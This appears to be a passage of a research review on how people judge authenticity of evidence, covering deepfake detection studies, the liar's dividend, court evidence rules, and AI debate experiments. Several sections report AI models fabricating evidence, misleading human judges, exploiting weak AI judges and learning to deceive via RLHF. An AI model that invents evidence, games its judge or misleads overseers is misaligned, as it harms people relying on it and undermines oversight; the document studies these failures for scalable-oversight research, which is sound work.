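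Still pictures of faces are much harder to judge. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, with better results on genuine faces than on fake ones. Accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. An earlier meta-analysis of 56 papers on deepfakes is titled *As good as chance*. Results vary so much between studies that the average poorly predicts how well someone will do with a new kind of forgery.

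### What warnings do to belief in genuine video

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested a natural remedy, warning people that some of what they see may be fake, on about 1,100 people in the UK using clips of Tom Cruise. Two groups watched five videos without a warning and then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. In the group that saw only genuine videos, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% in the group whose fourth video was a deepfake, so the deepfake had no detectable effect.

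A third group saw the same videos as the second but learned beforehand that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake and nothing else. Everyone else wrongly picked at least one genuine video, and 45% of the group picked more than one.

This scoring is strict, since someone who judged each video correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time. Among participants who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The experiment also can't show how much the warning helped, because the unwarned groups answered a different question.

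Among people shown the videos without a warning, those who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd. But Lewis and colleagues found no sign that they were better at noticing the actual deepfake, so knowing about the technology had apparently only made them more suspicious.

Other experiments found the same side effect more directly. Lewis and colleagues describe work by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which a general warning about deepfakes increased disbelief in the accompanying clips, whether real or fake. General warnings about misinformation have also lowered trust in both true and false headlines. Warnings about a specific item reduce trust in authentic material less, but in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a specific warning did not stop the fake confession video from influencing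 viewers.

*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* (Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht) reports an experiment that gave participants feedback on their performance to reduce overconfidence. Their accuracy did not improve, and they became more inclined to think that later videos were deepfakes. A standing notice to overseers that "AI systems sometimes fabricate evidence" would probably work like a general warning.

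### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. Such a claim becomes more believable as the public learns more about forgery. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, some dishonest debaters similarly persuaded the judge that an honest opponent was lying.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the first series of experiments on whether politicians gain support by dismissing real, embarrassing incidents as misinformation, with 15,287 Americans in total. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician said something embarrassing. Some then read a statement blaming misinformation, which the researchers had written but attributed to the politician. When participants had read about the incident, these statements raised support for the politician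 by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with silence. In one experiment, the statements lowered the share of participants who believed the politician had really said the words from 44% to about 36%, though earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change in belief. When participants had watched a video of the incident, the statements had no significant effect on support in three of four comparisons.

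The advantage may have little to do with deepfakes or fears about misinformation. In a comparison using text, a politician who called the story misinformation did not do significantly better than one who simply denied it.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that politicians can't benefit from falsely calling a genuine video fake. Half of the videos in the American experiments had been somewhat familiar to participants, and familiar material tends to seem truer. They therefore showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated how manipulated the video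 seemed and how good a leader the politician seemed on seven-point scales, with higher numbers meaning more manipulated or a better leader.

| Rating | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Video seems manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |

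The false claim clearly worked better than the apology. But an apology confirms that the video is genuine, so it may have removed doubts that participants would otherwise have had. The study had no third group that heard nothing from the politician, so its results don't show how much doubt the false claim added. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from doubts about the video. Much of the rest could be because admitting to being drunk at work lowered the apologizing politician's ratings.

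The German and American results are therefore compatible. The American video experiments compared the false claim with silence, which is a harder test. The incidents also differed. An editor can make speech sound slurred, but a clearly spoken insult is harder to explain away. Public awareness of deepfakes may also have grown between the American experiments in 2021 and 2022 and the German one in early 2024. Even after the first politician had apologised, participants on average placed the genuine video at about the midpoint of the scale, "undecided".

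The results for text are probably the better guide to debate, where the evidence is usually a quotation and the judge has to rely on the debaters for whether it is real. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found in a further experiment that a fact-check can eliminate the liar's gain. That is encouraging for verification marks, because software that finds the quotation in the story is a kind of instant fact-check.

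### A mock jury and a real airstrike video

All these participants judged alone, and none had to reach a verdict. The TRUE project at Swansea University, which studies trust in recordings made by ordinary people, ran a more realistic exercise in September 2023. The researchers filmed a fictional criminal trial about an airstrike in Yemen, showed it to mock jurors and analysed transcripts of their deliberations.

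The main evidence was a real video posted to Twitter. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust* describes it as apparently showing a second strike landing while rescuers tried to pull an injured person from the rubble. Bellingcat, a non-profit that specialises in online investigations, had verified the video. The defence argued that jurors should not rely on a post whose maker was unknown and could not testify.

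Deepfakes were a minor concern for the jurors. According to Jenkins and colleagues, who work on the project, jurors generally accepted that the video was authentic because they trusted the expert witness. They spent more time on whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some accepted the expert's analysis but hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it was not there to testify.

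The study shows what jurors talk about, but not how well they tell real footage from fake. The footage was genuine and an expert vouched for it, so jurors who believe every video would have behaved in much the same way. To measure how well jurors detect fakes, the researchers would have needed to show a fabricated clip to another set of jurors in the same trial. They would also have needed a version without the expert to find out how much the expert's word mattered. The defence's attack on the anonymous source probably shaped the discussion too. Jurors might have deliberated very differently if the defence had called the video a deepfake.

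Once an expert they trusted had settled whether the video was authentic, the jurors moved on to what it proved. That is efficient if the expert is right. In AI oversight, the same habit would let a forgery through with little discussion if the audited system could influence the person or tool that verifies evidence.

### Few confirmed forgeries, and some false alarms

Courts have so far rarely faced the problem that these experiments simulate. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, surveyed judges about deepfakes. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn, reports that 98% of the more than 900 judges who replied had never encountered a deepfake challenge, while 15 had.

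Pfefferkorn knows of no case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted a deepfake, and thinks the risk of losing their licence strongly deters lawyers from doing so. A few people who represented themselves have tried, and judges rejected their evidence. Tan and colleagues mention an early case in which a California court penalised a party for submitting an AI-generated video of a supposed witness.

The survey covers only federal courts, and it counts challenges, so it would miss any forgery that nobody noticed. Tan and colleagues point to refund disputes in which customers allegedly sent sellers AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, and the platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were real. An AI debater's position is closer to that of these customers than to that of a lawyer. The customers risk much less than a lawyer does, and few people have time to investigate a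 small claim.

Parties have also tried to exploit the liar's dividend in court. Jenkins and colleagues list three examples, all unsuccessful. One comes from the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In a case about a failure of Tesla's semi-automatic driving system, someone suggested that an interview with Elon Musk might have been a deepfake. In the third, accusers wrongly claimed that Raffaella Spone had made deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. The Spone case shows that a false allegation of forgery can harm the person accused as well as discredit the evidence.

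Judges seem to resist such tactics better than participants in online experiments do. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the survey that an unsupported claim that evidence is a deepfake will fail in most federal courtrooms. Debate could use a similar rule, under which the judge ignores unsupported accusations of fabrication. The rule would be easier to apply if the accuser could use software to search the story.

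### Screening by a judge or testing by an opponent

Legal scholars disagree about whether courts need new rules. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires the party who offers an item to give some evidence that it is what they claim, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence*. This is a fairly low bar, and the jury usually decides how much to believe the item.

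Supporters of reform want judges to stop more suspect recordings before jurors see them. Cheng (2026) disagrees with their main proposals but summarizes them in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*. Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm would admit a suspected fake only if its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect. Rebecca Delfino would have the judge first decide whether the item is more likely than not to be authentic, and John LaMonaca would require corroboration. Supporters argue partly that people are not critical enough of images and recordings and have trouble putting a fake out of their minds once they have seen it. The experiments on retracted information support the second point.

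Cheng thinks the existing rules are enough, because people adjust their trust to how easy something is to forge. They accept banknotes without much thought since counterfeits are rare, but are more cautious about a witness's statements because anyone can lie. If convincing fakes become common, Cheng expects jurors to trust recordings less and look instead at who is vouching for them. Courts once treated photographs similarly, as illustrations of a witness's testimony. Cheng accepts that jurors who don't know about deepfakes may make mistakes for a while, but notes that jurors also misjudge eyewitnesses, and there is usually no special rule of evidence to prevent that.

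In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) imagine forged recordings identical to genuine ones, so that no expert or software could tell them apart. Jurors would then have to rely on context, such as where a recording came from and whether it fits the other evidence. The authors argue that courts have long dealt with lying witnesses this way, and that the best safeguard is still for opposing parties to probe each other's evidence.

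The two defences of the existing rules rely on different mechanisms. The adjustment Cheng describes is a change in response bias. It is rational if the lower trust matches the real frequency of forgery, but mock jurors have been poor at scaling the weight of evidence to its strength. Probing the context could improve discrimination between genuine and fake recordings, because the two usually have different histories. Some support for this comes from Salerno and colleagues' mock juries, whose members lost trust in the weaker expert once a lawyer had exposed specific flaws. No study here has tested such probing with a forgery that has no visible flaw.

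Screening keeps the fakes that a judge excludes away from jurors. But the judge has to recognise those fakes, and the recognition experiments tested lay people, so they give no reason to think that judges would do better. If one image in twenty were fabricated and a judge had the same error rates as Tan and colleagues' participants, about 91% of the images the judge excluded would be genuine. A party can defend a genuine exhibit to a sceptical jury, but has little chance to defend one that the judge has excluded.

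The federal courts have not yet chosen between these positions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) treats machine output and deepfakes as separate problems. A proposed Rule 707 would cover machine output that would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human expert had offered it. A draft Rule 901(c) would cover deepfakes that are hard to detect. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the committee did not advance Rule 707, which had drawn more than 70 written comments, and declined to publish Rule 901(c) for comment when it met on 7 May 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary.

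Accounts differ on whether judges want the rules changed. Starling Lab reports that only 5 of the 15 judges who had encountered a deepfake challenge thought the committee should consider changing the rules. Baker Botts writes that a majority favoured a rule, but it may be describing a larger group of respondents.

Technical proof of origin could make some of this dispute unnecessary. The C2PA standard, for example, attaches a cryptographic record to a file so that others can check where it came from. But coverage is patchy, and cameras that support the standard can cost $9,000. Pfefferkorn worries that lawyers may teach jurors to distrust evidence without such a record, such as pictures from an ordinary phone. Verification marks in debate could have the same effect. A judge who gets used to seeing genuine quotations highlighted may discount an honest summary of a long passage because software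 can't check the summary by matching it word for word.

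## Experiments with human judges in AI debate

In a debate, a verification mark shows the judge whether an outside check found a quotation in its source. The two experiments that made debate look promising for human judges both used such marks, so the judges seldom had to work out whether a quotation was real. Later experiments had no outside check, and false evidence could reach the judge, but the researchers still measured verdicts and confidence rather than which evidence the judge believed. Human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser in all of these experiments, but how well they would recognise a fabricated quotation remains largely unknown.

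### Hiding the story and marking the quotations

In early experiments, one or two short turns of argument did not help people answer hard questions about stories they hadn't read. Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people. They used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and kept only those that most readers got wrong in 45 seconds and all readers got right with unlimited time. They gave the judge two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. All the texts were old science fiction stories, so general knowledge was of little use. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

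Each debate began with the judge stating these probabilities. The two debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which the judge and debaters took turns. The judge saw new speeches only once both debaters had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest. A side panel listed every quotation so far in the order of the story. After each round the judge could stop, or lose 0.05 points and continue. A judge who stopped with 90% on the right answer lost 0.15 points, compared with 3.3 for 90% on the wrong answer. This scoring rewarded judges for reporting honest probabilities.

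Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story but used AI debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Most later work on debate with hidden texts and certified quotations goes back to these two experiments. Khan and colleagues' program, which resembled one from an earlier Anthropic project, checked quotations in four steps:

1. The debater puts tags around any words it quotes from the story.
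2. The program strips the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
3. If the quotation now appears word for word in the story, the program marks it as verified. Otherwise it marks it as unverified.
4. The program ignores any quotation that the debater left untagged.

The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could also see which quotations were marked as verified, and the researchers encouraged them to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotations.

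A verified mark shows only that the quoted words appear in the story. If a doubtful crew member asks, "The air was running out?", a debater can quote the words as a plain statement, and the program will verify them because it ignores the question mark. It would also verify the same words cut from "Nobody believed the air was running out."

An unverified mark is also ambiguous. An honest debater who replaces "he" with "the captain", or skips a few words in the middle of a sentence, gets the same mark as one who invented the line. A judge who treats every unverified quotation as an invention will sometimes commit wrongful discounting. To find quotations that were probably invented, Khan and colleagues looked for ones longer than seven words that did not overlap with the story. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these than the weaker models did, and most of its quotations passed the check. The human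 judges in the main experiment read only GPT-4-Turbo's arguments, so they probably saw few fabricated quotations, marked or not.

### Accuracy with marked quotations

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, when the judges had more practice. This probably helped consultancy, if it had any effect. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

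Khan and colleagues did find an advantage for debate when the debaters were AI models. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument and a model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. They recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate run on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript.

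More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues think this is because, with these stories, skill helps a debater more on the right side than on the wrong one. Human judges were also less accurate when both debaters were weaker, which fits this explanation. But a program verified the quotations in all these experiments, and persuasive skill might help debaters differently if they could invent quotations.

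### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations mattered by running three versions of each protocol, in which the debaters or consultants could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone. Their explanation is that an adviser defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and that any free text gives it some room to mislead. They allowed both in the main experiment because the combination is more natural for people to read.

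The judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, and nobody repeated the test with people. The test also removed the quotations along with their marks, which left the judge with less information about the story as well as less certainty about it. Measuring how much the marks themselves helped would require showing the judge the same quotations with and without them.

AI judges also sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified, despite being told not to trust them. Khan and colleagues list this among several biases but don't give a rate. It is unclear whether people would do the same, because the AI judges differed from the human ones in other ways. The AI judges were overconfident, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, while the human judges were underconfident in debates and hardly affected by the order. But mock jurors often fail to ignore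 evidence that a judge tells them to disregard, so I would not assume that people always heed an "unverified" mark.

Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges partway through the preliminary experiments, and 13 of the 16 who replied (81%) said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. These are self-reports collected before the final test. Relying on quotations was sensible because the researchers had told the judges that verified quotations were the one thing they could trust, but the same habit would make a judge easy to fool in a debate without a quotation check.

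### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Judges gave the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, 161 wrong verdicts in all. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of each story to find out why. A wrong verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Wrong consultancy verdicts | Wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the wrong consultant | 74% | – |
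| Judge trusted the wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Correct side chose its quotations poorly | 13% | 67% |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent properly | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Correct side used unverified quotations | 3% | 0% |

The most common failure in consultancy is selective evidence, which marking quotes as authentic can't prevent. When the judge asks whether anything in the story points the other way, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer offers nothing. An honest consultant with no contrary evidence to offer would respond the same way.

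In debate, a debater can quote a line that the opponent left out, and most wrong verdicts came from the correct debater doing this badly. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the correct debater quoted something else or repeated an old quotation. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human debaters. The correct debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of their wrong debate verdicts. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or right after changing their mind.

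Excessive trust was involved in 14% of wrong consultancy verdicts, or about 3% of all consultancies. In these cases, the judge went along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often judges believed convincing invented quotations, which the program's marks were there to prevent. The marks are also part of the reason the figure is low, so it can't show that people would manage without them.

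Khan and colleagues write that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who can't see the real story would have no way to find out. That is perhaps a little too pessimistic, since an honest opponent would object and the judge would at least know that the two accounts conflict. But the judge would have to choose between them without any text known to be genuine. The researchers expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that can be checked, such as trusted publications, mathematical software or experimental data. They also point out that their debaters' training had encouraged honesty, so the results may not carry over to deceptive models.

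### Contested claims and judges' prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. They judged whether claims were true, such as one that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

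| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was under five points and not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours debate, because the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from those who had already done consultancies, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These judges were only about two points more accurate before the debates began, so the selection probably doesn't account for the whole difference, although more careful judges might also benefit more from debate.

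The consultancy results also show how readily people believe a single adviser. Based on Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Treating these as acceptance rates gives a *d′* of about 0.7 and a strong bias towards acceptance (*c* of about −0.7). Mainstream judges sided with wrong consultants in 71% of sessions, and sceptics did so in 53%. Judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

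False evidence could reach these judges. The researchers gave the debaters and consultants a pool of web sources for each claim and deliberately included misinformation, to imitate what people encounter online. The judges could not see the sources. The researchers instructed the AI systems to put key evidence in a tag whose name implied it was verified, and to add the web address. Since the systems attached the tags themselves, a tag meant only that the system claimed to have a source. Yet the researchers instructed some of the AI judges in the same project to count evidence as verified whenever it came with a tag and an address.

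An accurate quotation from a misinformation site is authentic evidence even if its content is false, because it is what the debater presents it as. A judge would need to question the site rather than the quotation. Judges could also have seen fabricated evidence. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand short search results into longer passages so that there would be enough to cite. They tried to keep these passages faithful to the originals, but anything GPT-4o added would have gone to the judge under the address of a real website. A debater could also have misquoted a passage. The researchers don't report how often any of this happened or whether judges believed the false evidence.

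### Debates without any sources

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment, published in October 2026, had no sources to quote. Of the 92 judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 away from it, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who dealt with a single consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than in the debate group.

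The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely by chance, and with 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. In two other groups, which read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 people, it rose from about 48% to 59%, which is still a useful gain.

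Invented facts were probably common in these debates. Each debater had to defend an assigned statement and a broader belief behind it, even where this conflicted with the model's knowledge. In one pair of statements, the true one was that the Joint European Torus, a British fusion experiment, had set a record by producing 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had failed to produce any plasma. A debater can't defend the false statement for three rounds without denying or inventing facts, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that debaters on the false side had to construct their supporting evidence. No program marked the invented evidence, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

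Of the human debate experiments described so far, this is therefore the closest to a test of unmarked fabrication, and judges still improved. But the researchers didn't count the fabricated claims or ask judges which facts they believed. In one debate about supersonic aircraft, one side mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, while the other maintained that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle that without judging the evidence. The topics were obscure, but most people know something about a few of them, and this knowledge helps them catch false claims, as a quotation check does in the story experiments.

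### Comparing the four experiments

The consultants in these experiments were right about half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score about 50%.

| Experiment | What supported the arguments | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations marked as verbatim | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations marked as verified or unverified | 88% | 78% |
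| Rahman and colleagues | Citations that the debaters tagged themselves | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | The debaters' own assertions | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that outside marks are worth 20 points or more. The story judges began with almost no information, so they had the most to learn, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Correcting an existing belief is harder. The judges also had different amounts of practice, and the debaters behind these figures were people in the first experiment and AI models of different generations in the others.

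Debate beat consultancy by about ten points every time, with or without outside marks. That may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that an opponent helps even when the judge can't be sure any of the evidence is genuine.

None of the four experiments directly varied whether the evidence was authentic. To do so, researchers would have to show some judges a genuine line and others an invented one in an otherwise identical debate, and measure how much each line changed their judgments.

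### Pooling several judges' verdicts

Asking several judges can make up for the unreliability of one. Khan and colleagues had between four and eight verdicts on each question under each protocol, and combined them in different ways. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges and raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is close to the accuracy expected if judges made mistakes independently, in which case a majority of five judges who are each right 88% of the time would be right about 99% of the time.

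The researchers don't know whether pooling mostly cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. The difference is important for fabricated evidence, because an invented line affects only one vote if the judges read different debates but can affect every vote if they all read the same one. If a fabrication is good enough to convince 60% of judges, a single judge gets the answer wrong 60% of the time, but a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time. Khan and colleagues saw a mild version of this with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Taking a majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by four points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy, where a wrong consultant can mislead every vote in the same way.

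Carro and colleagues also report large gains from voting, though most of the improvement seems to come from the debate itself. After the experiment, they sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three. Accuracy by simple majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only a few points. Larger panels might add more, although Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from going from three AI judges to seven.

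### Weak judges that check and weak judges that trust

Developers would like to use debate to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. People are too slow and expensive to judge millions of debates, so AI judges weaker than the models they assess would do much of the judging. It therefore matters a great deal whether these judges check the arguments or simply believe one of the debaters.

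Some of Carro and colleagues' AI judges clearly weren't checking the arguments. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, chose the right answer 68% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27% when it came second. Reading debates lowered its overall accuracy from 72% to 48%, but raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, from 85% to 90%.

Carro and colleagues also summarise work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) on weak AI judges. On code and logic problems, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge may have been adopting the debater's opinion, which improves accuracy only if the debater knows more. But a judge who checked each criticism could show the same pattern, because a debater that can't recognise a wrong answer will seldom find a real flaw in it.

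Accuracy alone may not distinguish a judge who simply trusts a critic from one who checks its reasons. Suppose a critic says whether an answer is right, and its opinion is correct 80% of the time. A judge who always believes the critic is also right 80% of the time. A judge who examines the critic's reasons, accepting 90% of its correct opinions and 40% of its wrong ones, is right only slightly more often, 84% of the time. If training then teaches the critic to win rather than to be accurate, and its opinions become correct only half the time, the trusting judge's accuracy falls to 50%. The checking judge is still right 75% of the time, provided the critic's new mistakes are no harder to spot than its old ones.

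That last condition may well fail. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Training on human approval has also produced fabricated arguments, so using a human judge doesn't remove the problem. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a reasonable first test of whether a judge checks claims or trusts them. By that test, Rahman and colleagues' human judges did some checking but relied much more on trust.

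## Experiments with a single AI adviser, AI critics and invented citations

People who consult an AI system usually hear from one adviser, with no opponent to contradict it and no program marking which quotations are real. In experiments on this situation, AI models that were free to lie changed people's beliefs about as much as models arguing for the truth. References raised readers' trust even when invalid, and readers seldom checked them. AI critics and automatic citation checks can help, but they miss some fabrications and wrongly flag some genuine material.

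### Conversations with an AI model that may lie

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI model, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated their belief again. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

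The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The second gave the same instructions to the ordinary GPT-4o. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker with web access then rated the model's claims for its side.

| Model | Belief after arguing for | Claims rated false | Belief after arguing against | Claims rated false |
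|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When allowed to lie, the model was about equally persuasive arguing for or against the conspiracy. Participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for it as slightly stronger, but in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the AI received better overall ratings when it argued against the conspiracy.

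Telling the model to be accurate greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy and barely affected its case against it. But the instruction did more than remove false claims. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it raised belief by between seven and eight points, 64% of the ordinary model's effect. By a rough calculation, a little under half of the drop in the average effect, from 11.9 to 4.6 points, came from the model failing to argue its side. The comparison is also between separately recruited groups, and the researchers label the third experiment exploratory.

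### Why the effect of one fabricated item is still unknown

The 13.6 points can't be attributed to the false claims alone, because the researchers randomly assigned the side the model took but not the individual claims, and they did not ask participants which claims they believed. An average conversation in the first experiment contained about 13 specific, checkable claims about the theory, of which perhaps three or four were false. A participant might have believed an invented document, drawn the wrong conclusion from a true fact, or just enjoyed hearing a confident expert agree with them.

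Selective evidence may account for much of the effect. When the model promoted a theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in the first experiment. This comparison isn't randomised either, since it may have been easier for the model to stay accurate about theories that had some truth in them. Still, Costello and colleagues conclude that a model can mislead people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context.

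The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and newer models, had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims for the theory were false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82.1% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. The most persuasive of these three models therefore had the smallest share of false claims, though the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

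People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less in both directions. These look like differences in response bias, since neither group was clearly better at telling a good case from a bad one.

Participants were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a pretend social media post before and after the conversation. Conversations in which the AI argued against the theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in which it promoted the theory raised that proportion by only about 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. An overseer who has to sign a finding might be similarly careful, although writing a pretend post is very different from conducting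 an audit.

### What a thorough correction can do

After the conversations promoting the theory, participants learned that the AI might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of a model then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. Ending that low may have been reasonable, since an exposed fabrication is evidence against the claim. The correction appears to have worked much better than retractions usually do in experiments, where the retracted information tends to keep some influence. But participants had a second conversation about the theory, whereas those experiments typically use a short retraction. The researchers also measured belief immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the correction lasted.

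In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their new disbelief persisted. This is encouraging because a correction that merely made people distrust everything the AI had told them would have weakened that disbelief too.

### Advisers trained on human approval

The models in those experiments misled people because someone told them to. A model can also learn to mislead people when its developers only want it to be helpful. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of. Human approval is expensive to collect, so a second model usually imitates it.

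In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. They first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, to imitate the arguments people had written in Michael and colleagues' experiment. They then trained it against a reward model that imitated human judgements collected by Khan and colleagues. In a second version, the reward model imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. They trained a separate model to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests.

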